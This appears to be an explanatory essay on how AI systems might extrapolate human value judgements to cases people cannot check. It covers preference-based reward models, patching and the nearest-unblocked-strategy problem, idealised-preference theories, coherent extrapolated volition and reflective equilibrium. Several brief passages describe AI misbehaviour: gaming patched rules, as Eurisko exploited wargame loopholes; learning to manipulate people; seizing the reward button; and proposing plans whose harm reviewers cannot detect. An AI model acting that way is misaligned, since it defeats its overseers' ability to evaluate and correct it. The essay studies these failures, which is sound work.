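# Extrapolating human value judgements to situations people cannot evaluate

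## The problem of judging what people cannot check

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want. In much of its practical work, people judge whether a system's output is good, or which of two outputs is better, and developers train the system to earn more favourable judgements. This works to the extent that the judgements are right. People can judge some outputs immediately and others only after research, discussion or long thought, and they would presumably misjudge some outputs however long they spent on them.

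A person's *initial judgement* is the verdict they give quickly, and their *considered judgement* is the verdict they give after deliberation. The second often reverses the first. A learning system that studied enough of these reversals might infer what kinds of mistake people make, and then estimate the correct verdict in situations where no amount of thought would expose the mistake. This idea goes back at least to a 2017 online exchange under a post by the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong.

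### From comparisons to scores

Developers usually turn human verdicts into a training signal by fitting a *reward model* to them. The reward model scores outputs, and developers use those scores to train another system. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled this technique up to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to collect reward. Their agents played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. The researchers showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which clip they preferred. People took three to five seconds on average to answer. Meanwhile, the agent kept training on the reward model's current scores, and the researchers kept refitting the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.

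The fit relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of 1952 that converts pairwise comparisons into scores. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture on training language models from human feedback, gives the version for text, which amounts to this:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are two responses to the same prompt, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores that the reward model gives them. The expression on the right is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The prediction depends only on the difference in scores. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the cross-entropy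 loss, which is the sum of $-\log P$ over all comparisons, where $P$ is the predicted probability of the choice the person made. A confident prediction of the wrong choice therefore adds a lot to the loss.

The reward model's training loss does not depend on whether the person chose correctly. Suppose that 80% of readers prefer a flawed plan to a sound one. The loss is smallest when the model predicts exactly that 80%, which happens when the flawed plan scores $\ln 4$, or about 1.4 points, above the sound one. Asking more readers makes this estimate more precise, but the flawed plan still scores higher. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Because random answers are split evenly between the two options, this assumption keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95% but still gives the more popular option the higher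 probability. A reward model can still be more reliable than any single rater, since careless slips average out over many raters, but a mistake that most of them share does not. To be more accurate than the majority, the model has to learn something beyond what people chose, such as the conditions under which their choices go wrong.

In the same experiments, raters could mark two clips as incomparable, and the researchers then left the pair out of the data. This removes the comparisons raters know they cannot make but keeps the ones they confidently get wrong.

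The method still worked well where people could see what they were judging. With 700 comparisons it nearly matched ordinary training on the simulated robot tasks, and with 900 it taught a one-legged robot to do backflips in less than an hour. The researchers could check the standard robot tasks against the true reward function, but no such function existed for the backflips, so they could only have people watch the result. On the Atari game Qbert, training on real human feedback failed to get past the first level, which the researchers thought might be because short clips of the game are confusing to evaluate.

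Collecting preferences makes sense because, as Lambert puts it, judging is far easier than generating. People can reliably say which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves. That holds for poems about goldfish and for most of what people ask of a chatbot. When people can't reliably judge the answers, the usual test of a reward model also fails, because it measures how accurately the model predicts human preferences. A reward model that reproduced a common mistake would score higher than one that corrected it. Training against the reward model then makes matters worse, in Lambert's account, because systematic biases pass from the data into the reward model and heavy optimisation amplifies them.

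### Three research plans

Suppose that an AI system writes research plans for a medical laboratory, and that the staff decide which plans to carry out.

If a plan proposes to test a drug without a comparison group, a competent reader will reject it within minutes. This is a *clear case*, one that people judge quickly and correctly.

Another plan looks sound, and the reader's initial judgement is to accept it. After a day of tracing its figures back to their sources, the reader finds that the plan uses a standard error from an earlier paper as if it were a standard deviation, so the trial would be far too small to detect anything. This is a *deliberation case*, one that people judge correctly only after deliberating.

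The remaining plan has thousands of interdependent steps. Each step passes inspection, but together they lead to a result that the laboratory ought not to want, through an interaction too intricate for any reader to follow. The staff would accept the plan whether they checked it for a day or for ten years. It is an *uncheckable case*, one that people may misjudge however long they deliberate.

| Plan | Initial judgement | Considered judgement | Correct verdict |
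|---|---|---|---|
| No comparison group (clear case) | reject | reject | reject |
| Misread figure (deliberation case) | accept | reject | reject |
| Intricate interaction (uncheckable case) | accept | accept | reject |

A learner can observe the two middle columns but never the last one. This matters for the intricate plan because a truly excellent plan would also be accepted twice, so the human records of the two would be the same. No one can assemble a training set of plans like the intricate one with their flaws marked, either, because a plan whose flaw someone has found by deliberating is a deliberation case.

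The verdict on a plan also depends on both facts and values. Running a trial would help settle the factual question of whether it is large enough, but no instrument can measure whether the laboratory should want the result, which is a question of value. The last column of the table assumes that a correct verdict exists even where nobody could reach it, and that assumption needs its own defence.

### One patch after another

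The proposal to learn from reversed verdicts grew out of a more ordinary difficulty, the *nearest unblocked strategy* problem. Arbital, an online reference on alignment, describes its general form in an entry of the same name. A system's decision rule ranks some action $X$ highest. The designers dislike $X$ and add a penalty $P$ that they think excludes it. The highest-ranked action may then be $X'$, the action most similar to $X$ that does not trigger $P$.

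Armstrong (2017), in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, explained why this should be expected. The system tried the bad behaviour because it scored well, and similar behaviours probably score well too. In his example, a cleaning robot hurries through its work and knocks over a white vase. The designers add a patch that forbids breaking white vases. The robot then breaks a blue vase, so they add a patch for blue ones. After further runs, they add patches for red vases, mauve-turquoise vases, and black vases with cloisonné enamel.

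In the discussion under *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a commenter quoted the computer scientist Douglas Lenat on a real case involving Eurisko, his program for discovering strategies. In a naval wargame, players had to hold back a minimum share of their fleet's tonnage as fuel tenders. Eurisko's design used warships as the tenders, which could then trade places with damaged ships at the front. From 1982 the tournament directors changed the rules to slow this exchange. By Lenat's account, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole involved a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility.

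Armstrong suggested treating the patches as data. From the rules about white, blue and red vases, a learner could infer the general rule "don't break vases". He hoped the learner could also generalise much further, inferring from patches such as "don't vacuum the cat", "don't use bleach on paintings" and "don't obey human orders when the human is drunk" that it should not imprison small children. He left open whether people could supply enough patches for that, and whether the learner would learn "manipulate the human" instead.

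Commenters disagreed about how likely the good outcome was. One argued that neural networks tend to settle on the simplest hypothesis that fits, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule with a list of colours in it. Another accepted this for vases but pointed out that simplicity can also favour the wrong hypothesis. If people press a button to give reward, then "reward comes from people pressing the button" will often be the simplest explanation of the data, and a system that acts on it has reason to seize the button. A third found the set-up unrealistic, because a child whose grandfather shouts at him over a white vase does not conclude that he may break the blue ones, and people who patch real systems know to make their patches fairly general. This is a fair criticism of the vase example, but general patches help less with mistakes nobody has noticed, because people write patches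 only for what they have seen go wrong. Armstrong later commented under the post that he no longer really agreed with it.

### The familiarity proposal

Another part of the discussion concerned the original idea, which was to pick out actions that increased human approval but that people had specifically labelled as not legitimate, and have the system generalise from those. (*Approval* is the positive verdict a person gives or would give, whether or not it is correct.) A critic replied that, by default, the system should be expected to learn "legitimate if and only if a human would label it legitimate", which is itself a kind of approval. The scheme would need some extra ingredient to make the system generalise differently.

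The reply, presumably Armstrong's, offered one. Give every situation a *familiarity* score $F$, which measures how close it is to situations that people understand fully and quickly. The learner then treats human signals differently at different levels of $F$:

- At high familiarity, it takes the signals as accurate.
- At medium familiarity, it has examples in which people deliberated carefully and concluded that the original signals were wrong.
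- At low familiarity, it assumes in advance that some signals are wrong in ways that even careful deliberation cannot discern. Its task is to work out which, by extending what it found at medium familiarity.

The commenter argued that the learner should not simply converge on predicting approval, because it starts from the assumption that approval is sometimes false. The commenter offered this only as a suggestion and did not expect it to work as stated.

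The proposal would work roughly like this in the laboratory. The learner sees many plans that readers first accepted and then rejected. From these it builds an *error model*, a description of how and when human verdicts are wrong. Perhaps readers accept a plan too easily when it has long chains of dependent steps, or when its summary is unusually polished. The intricate plan is extreme in both respects, so the learner discounts the staff's acceptance of it, even though the staff never change their minds. The learner can estimate that the approval is mistaken without locating the flaw.

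The extrapolation depends mostly on the step from medium to low familiarity. At medium familiarity, the learner has examples of initial judgements being corrected by considered ones. At low familiarity, it has to correct the considered judgements themselves, without any examples of such corrections, so the designers have to supply the assumption that these judgements contain errors.

Another forum post, *What does it mean for correct operation to rely on transfer learning*, offers a way to classify this gap. Transfer learning means applying what a system learned in one domain to another. The post describes a program that predicts how a person would answer a question after a given period of thought. Developers can test it only on periods shorter than two weeks, because having people think for two weeks is too expensive, yet the rest of the system uses its predictions for ten weeks of thought.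 The post considers this risky but not hopeless, since the untested behaviour is analogous to the tested behaviour. It presents inferring human values from human behaviour as less promising, because it sees no such analogy there. A model can predict what people do and still be wrong about their values. The familiarity proposal is like the ten-week prediction if the errors that survive deliberation resemble the errors that deliberation removes. Otherwise, good performance on the deliberation cases is little evidence of how well the system will judge the intricate plan.

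Armstrong continued to work on related problems. *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019) discusses the patching problem again, together with Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once it becomes a target. In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he discussed his work on extending an AI's concepts sensibly to situations where things are different. The examples are "mass" after the discovery of special relativity and "hot dog" when applied to a new combination of sausage and bread.

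### The objections in the exchange

Giving the learner a familiarity score does not remove the worry about approval, because every correction in its data is also something people said, only later and after more thought. The hypothesis that "good is whatever people would call good after careful deliberation" fits the clear cases and the deliberation cases perfectly, but it implies that the intricate plan is good. Assuming in advance that deliberation sometimes fails rules out this hypothesis but does not identify where deliberation fails.

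The critic's main objection was that the scheme needs a good *prior*, the set of probabilities that a learner gives to the possible hypotheses before it sees any data. The prior over correct judgements must be good enough that, after updating on the cases people can check, the learner also gets right the cases where feedback is impossible even in principle. In the laboratory, one learner might attribute the staff's reversals to long chains of steps and another to polished summaries. The two might agree about every plan the staff have ever reversed but disagree about the next one. The critic thought the proposal was close to an earlier one and had the same objection to both.

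The reply was that the two proposals were not quite the same, and that people know something about what failure would look like. They can expect trouble from answers that seem seductive or are seductively presented, and from the extreme cases a system reaches when it maximises a quantity without restraint. That knowledge ought to be usable somehow.

A commenter elsewhere in the exchange suggested how designers might approach the correct reward function $f$ without ever having access to it. Suppose that a program $\tilde f$ gives the desired reward, between 0 and 1, except on certain vulnerabilities $\tilde a$, where it outputs 1 and should output 0. If the designers can generate such vulnerabilities about as effectively as the AI can, they could train a new reward function on the pairs $(\tilde a, -1)$ together with ordinary pairs $(a, \tilde f(a))$ from the agent's own actions. The commenter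 likened this to adversarial training, in which developers seek out inputs that fool a system and train on them, but conceded that it did not quite work as stated. It also requires designers to produce the failures, and for the intricate plan nobody knows how to produce one and recognise it as a failure.

The critic also questioned what "correct judgements" means. One obvious definition, the verdict a person would reach after thinking for long enough, has two problems. Nobody can isolate a person to think for 500 years and then ask for the result, and it is far from clear that the person would be a better judge by the end.

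## Idealised preferences as the standard of correctness

Five hundred years of thinking would give a judge only more time. Many philosophers have defended a more general definition, on which the correct verdict is the one a person would give under better conditions, such as full information, a vivid grasp of the options and sound reasoning. A person's *idealised preferences* are what they would want under those conditions. In the laboratory, a staff member who could follow the whole intricate plan would see where it led and reject it. No real staff member can follow it, but the definition only requires that they would reject the plan if they could, so the plan has a correct verdict even though nobody can reach it.

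Loeb (1995) identified two intuitions behind theories of this kind. The first is that what is good for a person must be linked to what moves her or could move her. The second, which he called the epistemic intuition, is that her fully informed motives are better than the ones she has while she is mistaken or ignorant. Idealisation starts from the person's own motives and corrects her mistakes and ignorance. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a blog post, argues that if disapproving of something were enough to make it wrong for the person who disapproves, nobody could be mistaken about right and wrong, and reflection would be pointless. The familiarity proposal also requires that mistakes be possible. Otherwise, a reader who accepts a plan and later rejects it has changed their mind without correcting anything.

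### What each theory idealises

Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) proposes that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them all vividly, has no personal stake or special attachments, and is consistent, but is otherwise a normal human being. Firth uses the same observer for everyone, while later theories mostly idealise the person whose good is in question, so the answer can differ from one person to the next.

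Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), asked which desires would survive if a person repeatedly and vividly brought the relevant facts to mind. As Murphy (1999) points out, Brandt required only knowledge of "established facts", whereas Peter Railton required full information. The difference matters for uncheckable cases. On Brandt's version, the staff may be right to accept the intricate plan, because nobody has established that it ends badly. Loeb objected that such a theory makes a person's good implausibly relative to the science of her day. The writer Gwern quotes this remark in *Against utilitarianism*, a forum summary of the debate.

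Railton also changed what the idealised person is asked. In the wording Murphy quotes, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his actual situation while fully informed and free of errors in reasoning. A fully informed researcher has no use for a pilot study, because she already knows the result, but she would still want her uninformed self to run one. Railton's idealised self is therefore an advisor, whose recommendations can differ from what she would do in her own position.

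David Lewis, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), held that something is a value if people would be disposed to value it under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. His conditions emphasise imagination more than factual knowledge. According to Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Lewis supported this by pointing out that people who are unsure whether something would be good for them ordinarily try to imagine it more fully.

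Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) gives reasoning a larger role. It defines what a person has reason to do as what her fully rational self would want her to do in her actual circumstances. Full rationality includes having the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and revising one's desires into a coherent set that one can justify. Smith expected fully rational people to converge on the same desires, a convergence that none of the definitions above guarantees.

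### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom used the term *indirect normativity* for giving a machine a standard of this general kind. The designers specify a criterion and leave the AI to work out what satisfies it, instead of writing down the right values themselves. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain that this approach is attractive because designers no longer have to finish moral philosophy first. They also note that many moral notions are hard to measure, whereas social scientists have established ways of measuring preferences. This is part of why idealised preferences, which start from actual ones, are a tempting target.

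The best-known proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), predates Bostrom's term. It begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*. Someone who knows where the diamond is and gives Fred box A does what he asked without helping him.

Extrapolating a person's volition requires a procedure that takes a description of their mind, along with whatever other information the system has, and outputs what they would want. Yudkowsky wanted the procedure to model people who knew more, thought faster (which he extended to include thinking smarter), and were more like the people they wish they were. For example, suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and gives a moral reason, but his real motive is hatred, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing.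 A Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the decision, so Yudkowsky would leave it out of Fred's volition. The modelled people would also have grown up further together, because people form their values partly through contact with one another.

Yudkowsky described the extrapolated volition with three measures that he admitted were ad hoc. *Spread* is how unpredictable it is, *muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. The laboratory's misread standard error is a short-distance case, since the reader would agree as soon as someone pointed out the mistake. At long distance, the present person would find the volition incomprehensible.

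"Coherent" means that many people's extrapolated volitions agree strongly, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might therefore outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the system to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring about a specific future. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists.

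Yudkowsky soon demoted these rules about agreement, because requiring compromise could make a flawed starting procedure too hard to replace. He meant extrapolated volition to be only an *initial dynamic*, a first procedure for finding out what procedure people would want instead. Extrapolation might also fail. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a forum post, contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a huge random board in Conway's Game of Life could end up empty. One can reasonably doubt that two such people would converge just by learning more. Yudkowsky's proposal partly allows for this, because the system is supposed to stop visibly and safely, rather than guess, if humanity's volition proves too chaotic to extrapolate.

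### Comparing lives from the inside

An advisor has to understand the options, which may be whole lives. *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) considers choices between a secular and a religious life, or a life in the arts and one in business. Whichever life a person picks, she will become someone who values some of what it contains. In a review of the article, Norlin (1995) contrasts this with choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, which doesn't change a person's tastes. Fully appreciating a life of sympathetic attention to others requires sensibilities that a life of "resolute obtuseness" would stifle. Rosati argues that an advisor who could appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she would have no independent personality on which to base a preference.

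David Sobel had made a similar argument in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), by asking how the advisor would get to know the lives. In Gwern's summary of the argument, an advisor who has only read about a life may miss what it is like to live it. If she lives the lives one after another, her memories of the earlier ones alter the later ones. Someone who has lived in a city, for example, can't then experience village life as a person who has known nothing else would. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she judges from a different standpoint each time, and her judgements may contradict one another.

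Gwern replied that the argument works only if the advisor must never err, since an advisor with incomplete information and occasional inconsistencies could still judge better than the person does now. The summary also covers two academic replies. Stephen Campbell proposed comparing lives in pairs and accepting a rough ranking, since nobody can rank ice cream flavours perfectly either. Anton Tupa doubted that the advisor needs to adopt the viewpoint of a life to assess it, because knowing facts about it may be enough. Norlin himself suggested requiring only what the person is capable of knowing, and thought Rosati might accept such a theory.

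This last suggestion may be good enough for ordinary questions about well-being, but it doesn't help with cases people cannot check. The laboratory staff cannot follow the intricate plan, so a standard that allows them only the knowledge they are capable of having would count their acceptance as correct. The standard needs a judge who can trace far more consequences than any real person can. The judge does not always need to be able to experience incompatible lives, since the staff could probably recognise the plan's result as bad if they foresaw it. Rosati's and Sobel's objection therefore matters most for plans that would change what people are like or what they care about.

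Rosati also doubted that the advisor's wishes have any authority over the person. The advisor needs empathy to grasp how a tactless person hurts her friends, but if the tactless person lacks empathy, she may not care what the advisor wants. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replied by counting a person's ideals among her motives, so that the standard can draw on the kind of person she hopes to be. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, raised a different difficulty for Railton. The advisor can't reasonably want someone to want something that it would be irrational for them to want, so her recommendations are limited to what she could reliably convey. In the laboratory, the advisor could not convey the intricate interaction. She might still convey the word "reject", but the staff would need grounds for trusting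 it.

### Why idealise if nothing is there to track?

Realists about value hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. The theories above appeal mostly to philosophers who deny this and think people's attitudes make things valuable. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) asked why such philosophers should look beyond the attitudes people already have.

Sobel quotes Enoch's analogy of a watch. It makes sense to check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be right, and there would be no such reason to check the battery. Similarly, improving a judge's conditions makes sense if the judge is trying to detect a value that already exists, but it is less clear what the improvement is for if the judge's desires create the value. An error model treats human judgement much like a watch that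 runs slow, so anyone who builds such a model has to say what a correct judgement would be.

Enoch considered several answers to his challenge. One is that idealised desires give more plausible results, but he thought a theory needs more in its favour than that. Another, from Lewis, is that people already try to inform themselves before trusting a desire. Enoch replied that people do this because they implicitly believe in values independent of them. He conceded that his challenge has much less force against philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value, and Sobel points out that many defenders of idealisation do propose this.

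Sobel's own answer is that idealisation gives a person an accurate understanding of what she is choosing. For example, to find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester has them clear their palate between flavours, keeps them equally hungry and varies the order. The tester can do all this blind, and these steps make sense even if only the taster's own reactions make a flavour their favourite. Enoch still disagreed in his reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

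Sobel's answer seems right for mistakes about the object. The staff approve of the intricate plan because they think it leads somewhere else, and correcting that belief doesn't require any value independent of theirs. But the answer does not obviously justify the richer kinds of idealisation. Fred may understand well what killing Steve would be like. To exclude the killing from Fred's volition, Yudkowsky has to give Fred's wish to be free of hatred priority over the hatred. Sobel notes Smith's complaint that theories based on a person's desires have no rationale for favouring a desire about desires over whichever desire is stronger. Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argues that both critics and defenders have overlooked how different the roles of idealisation can be. Correcting Fred's belief about a box is one such role, and removing his hatred is another.

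### Which idealised self?

Full information may also leave more than one answer possible. J. David Velleman, in *Brandt's Definition of 'Good'* (1988), pointed out that people can represent the same facts in ways that move them differently. The staff could learn that a drug will probably kill one trial participant in ten thousand, or they could imagine the death of one such participant in detail, and both representations would be accurate. Giving the staff every representation doesn't settle the matter, because the order in which they consider them may affect what they end up wanting.

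Someone also has to choose the procedure by which a person becomes informed and reflects. Full information is the part of a procedure that is most plausibly best whatever anyone values, but facts alone do not determine how much weight to give simple principles against strong intuitions, or whether a calm judge is better than an angry one. Using the procedure the person already endorses avoids imposing an outside standard, but people are often torn about how to reflect, and this puts their current views about reflection beyond criticism. Using the procedure they would endorse after idealisation is circular, and it is too easy a test to pass, since a successfully brainwashed person may well endorse the brainwashing.

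The same problem arises in distinguishing persuasion from manipulation. If people are discussing whether a trial is large enough, an observer can check whether the discussion tends to lead them to the truth. That test is unavailable if they are discussing what to care about for its own sake and no independent truth exists. A learner that counts every change of mind as progress could not tell whether people had gained an insight or fallen for a clever speech.

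One reply is to hope that the reasonable procedures converge, as Smith expected, but nobody can run them all to find out whether they do. The other is to accept some vagueness. A commenter under *Against utilitarianism* observed that a good definition of baldness should not draw a sharp line at a certain number of hairs. Likewise, if some of a person's well-informed selves recommend one life and some recommend another, perhaps neither life is better for her.

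### An approximate standard

This suggests a weaker standard. Let $p(x)$ be the share of reasonable idealisation procedures after which a person would accept plan $x$. Accepting is correct if $p(x)$ is close to 1, and rejecting is correct if it is close to 0. In between, there is no correct verdict. The word "reasonable" brings back part of the problem, since people will disagree about which procedures qualify, but many verdicts won't depend on where the line is drawn.

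The intricate plan can still have a definite verdict. If it would contaminate the laboratory's samples beyond repair, almost any version of the staff that understood this would reject it. A plan to make people permanently content with much less than they now want is harder to judge. People may endorse it if they imagine the contentment first, but refuse if they first consider what they would give up. If the procedures do give different verdicts, more examples of readers changing their minds cannot reveal the right answer, and if a learner must output "accept" or "reject", its output would be arbitrary. In such cases, Yudkowsky's preference for heeding a distant "no" more readily than a distant "yes" seems sensible, at least when the plan would be hard to undo.

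So the standard still works for many mistakes about consequences, but less reliably for changes in basic values. It is still a definition, though, and nobody can observe $p(x)$. Actual deliberation is evidence about $p(x)$ only if it improves the conditions that the standard idealises. Spending a day tracing figures to their sources improves them, but spending it with an insistent colleague may not. There are two separate questions: whether reflection settles on stable answers, and whether people in practice judge better after it.

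### Correctness that does not depend on reflection

Realists think a verdict could be wrong even if every idealised version of every person gave it. On their view, moral facts are what Dale and Saad call *stance-independent*, meaning that they hold regardless of anyone's attitudes. Realists can easily answer Enoch, because they think there are independent facts for moral judgements to track, just as there is a time for a watch to track. Realism also allows a more severe kind of uncheckable case, in which even the ideal judge is mistaken.

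Dale and Saad discuss *evolutionary debunking arguments*, which use the origins of human values to challenge their reliability. Suppose a person learns that someone gave her a pill designed to make her believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but she no longer has good grounds for it. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that natural selection significantly shaped human values and that knowing stance-independent moral truths would probably not have helped anyone reproduce. If she is right, our values are very unlikely to match such truths.

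This would be a serious problem for learning from reversed verdicts, because people rely on the same evolved values when they deliberate as when they answer quickly. If everyone's values share an error, deliberation may never produce a reversal that exposes it, and the learner would have nothing to extrapolate from. Street responded by dropping stance-independence and holding that moral facts are the output of some procedure applied to people's actual moral attitudes, which is close to the idealising theories. Dale and Saad call the standing of debunking arguments extremely controversial, but add that the arguments can affect how confident anyone should be in a moral view even if they are unsound.

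A realist could tell an AI system to follow whatever values the true moral theory endorses, which is another indirect target. The system would then need evidence about moral truth, and much of that evidence would presumably come from human reflection. The realist and the idealiser would therefore often use the same data, but they disagree about what the data are evidence of and whether agreement among ideal judges would settle which values are correct.

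### Norms tied to social roles

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the assumption that preferences are the right target. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, that some values cannot be measured on a common scale, and that preferences change over time and between contexts. They propose that an AI system should follow norms appropriate to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate and agree on those norms. The result would be many systems with different norms, rather than one system acting on the extrapolated wishes of humanity.

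Role norms could help with some cases that people cannot check. Suppose a research planner's norms forbid it to propose a plan whose consequences it cannot explain to the staff. The intricate plan violates this norm whether its result is good or bad, and the staff can tell that they haven't received an explanation they understand. They can then reject the plan without finding its flaw. But they would also lose an excellent plan that was too complicated to explain.

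Using norms still requires a standard of correctness. A clear but false explanation could convince the staff that the planner had followed the norm when it had not. The people who negotiate the norms can also be misinformed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour contractualist approaches, which base norms on what people could agree to. If this means what people would agree to when informed and reasonable, the approach still relies on idealisation, but applies it to a rule and not to every outcome. That may be enough for a planner that can affect only one laboratory. Dale and Saad suggest that the right target can vary with what a system can affect, and a system that could shape the whole future would face situations for which nobody had negotiated a norm.

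## Reflective equilibrium as a procedure

Nobody can observe what an ideal judge would say, but people can start reflecting from the views they already hold. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the dominant method for this in moral and political philosophy. A person adjusts her principles and her particular judgements to each other until they fit together and further reflection changes neither. This state is called *reflective equilibrium*.

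Nelson Goodman first proposed reflective equilibrium as a way to justify rules of inference, and John Rawls later named it and brought it into ethics (Beisbart and Brun, 2024, *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*). On Goodman's account, people should amend a rule if it permits an inference they refuse to accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to amend.

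### Adjusting judgements and principles

Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), began with the judgements people make when they are reasonably well informed, aren't frightened or upset, and don't stand to gain or lose from the answer. He called these "considered judgements", but *starting judgements* is a less confusing name, because they are only the input to the method and people may revise them later. The person then looks for principles that account for her starting judgements and extend them to further cases. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she revises whichever one she finds less credible on reflection.

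For example, a researcher at the laboratory might wonder what it may do to the people it studies. She starts with three judgements:

- It is wrong to give someone a risky drug while telling them it is harmless.
- It is acceptable to give a trial participant a dummy pill without revealing that it is a dummy.
- It is acceptable to study blood left over from routine tests without asking the patients.

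She proposes the principle that researchers must never hide from people what they are doing to them. This explains what is wrong with lying about the drug, but it also rules out the dummy pill. She remains confident that dummy pills are acceptable, because participants agree beforehand that they might get one. She therefore revises the principle to "Researchers may use people's bodies and samples only in ways those people have agreed to." The new principle allows the dummy pill and still forbids the lie, but it rules out the use of leftover blood. This time she realises that she had accepted the practice mostly because it is common, so she gives up the judgement and keeps the principle.

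She can now also apply her principle to cases she has never considered, such as sending participants' tissue to another laboratory. In this sense, reflective equilibrium is already a way of extrapolating from judged cases to unjudged ones. But she can't use it to determine whether the intricate plan violates the principle, because she can't work out what the plan would do.

### Narrow and wide equilibrium

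If the researcher stops here, having matched a principle to her starting judgements and made small repairs, she is in *narrow* reflective equilibrium. Rawls and the philosopher Norman Daniels favoured the *wide* version, in which a person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about other relevant subjects, such as psychology, economics or the nature of persons.

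In the example, the researcher might consider why consent matters. If it matters only because it protects people from harm, using anonymous leftover blood may not require it, and she should probably restore the judgement she gave up. If it matters because people have authority over their own bodies, her revision stands. Ideally she would examine every plausible principle and relevant argument, but Rawls doubted that anyone could do this.

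Daniels added an *independence constraint*, which requires background theories to have some support besides the judgements that support the principles. If the researcher believes in bodily authority only because it fits her new verdict on leftover blood, the theory adds nothing to the case for her principle. Michael DePaul thought the constraint was unnecessary, because someone who invented her background beliefs to suit her moral judgements would not be following the method anyway. But people can reuse the same evidence without noticing, and a learner that treated every agreement among a person's beliefs as independent evidence would become too confident.

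### Equilibrium as a fixed point

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 experiments on learning from comparisons, gave a mathematical version of the idea in *Implementing our considered judgment*, an essay on Arbital. He began by observing that the answer to one question usually depends on the answers to many others. For instance, the length of a flight depends on the weather, the crew and the congestion at the destination.

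Let $J$ be a function that immediately returns an answer to any written question. A person receives a question and has a few days to work on it. She can run experiments, write programs, talk to friends, and consult $J$ about anything she likes. $R[J]$ is the function that returns whatever answer she would write at the end. Since she can use $J$ as much as she wants, $R[J]$ should be at least as good as $J$. If

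$$J = R[J]$$

then her days of thought leave every answer unchanged, and $J$ is in reflective equilibrium. This definition does not separate principles from judgements. It covers all questions at once, including questions about how to approach other questions.

A $J$ that always gives the same answer to the same question may have no equilibrium. A contrary person could ask $J$ the yes-or-no question she was given and write the opposite of its answer. Allowing $J$ to give random answers solves this problem. If $J$ gives "yes" with probability $p$, the contrary person writes "yes" with probability $1-p$, and the two probabilities are equal at $p = 0.5$.

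The general argument uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Christiano limits each question and answer to one gigabyte, so there are finitely many of them, and a randomised $J$ amounts to a finite list of probabilities. The person's procedure turns each list into another one. If she consults $J$ a limited number of times, small changes to $J$ cause only small changes to her answers, so the procedure is continuous and, by the theorem, leaves at least one list unchanged.

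There may be several such lists, though, and the theorem doesn't pick out the best. Imagine that $J$ accepts a certain research plan with probability $p$, and that the person consults $J$ three separate times and follows the majority. She accepts if all three answers are "accept", which has probability $p^3$, or if exactly two are, which has probability $3p^2(1-p)$. One round of reflection therefore changes $p$ as follows:

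$$p \;\to\; 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

The values that stay the same are 0, 0.5 and 1. If the output of each round becomes the new $J$, the starting value determines the result:

| Starting $p$ | After one round | After two | After three | Tends towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.284 | 0.197 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.716 | 0.803 | 1 |

The equilibrium at 0.5 is also unstable, since the slightest push in either direction grows with every round. This person becomes more certain of whatever she was already inclined to think, whether or not the plan is good.

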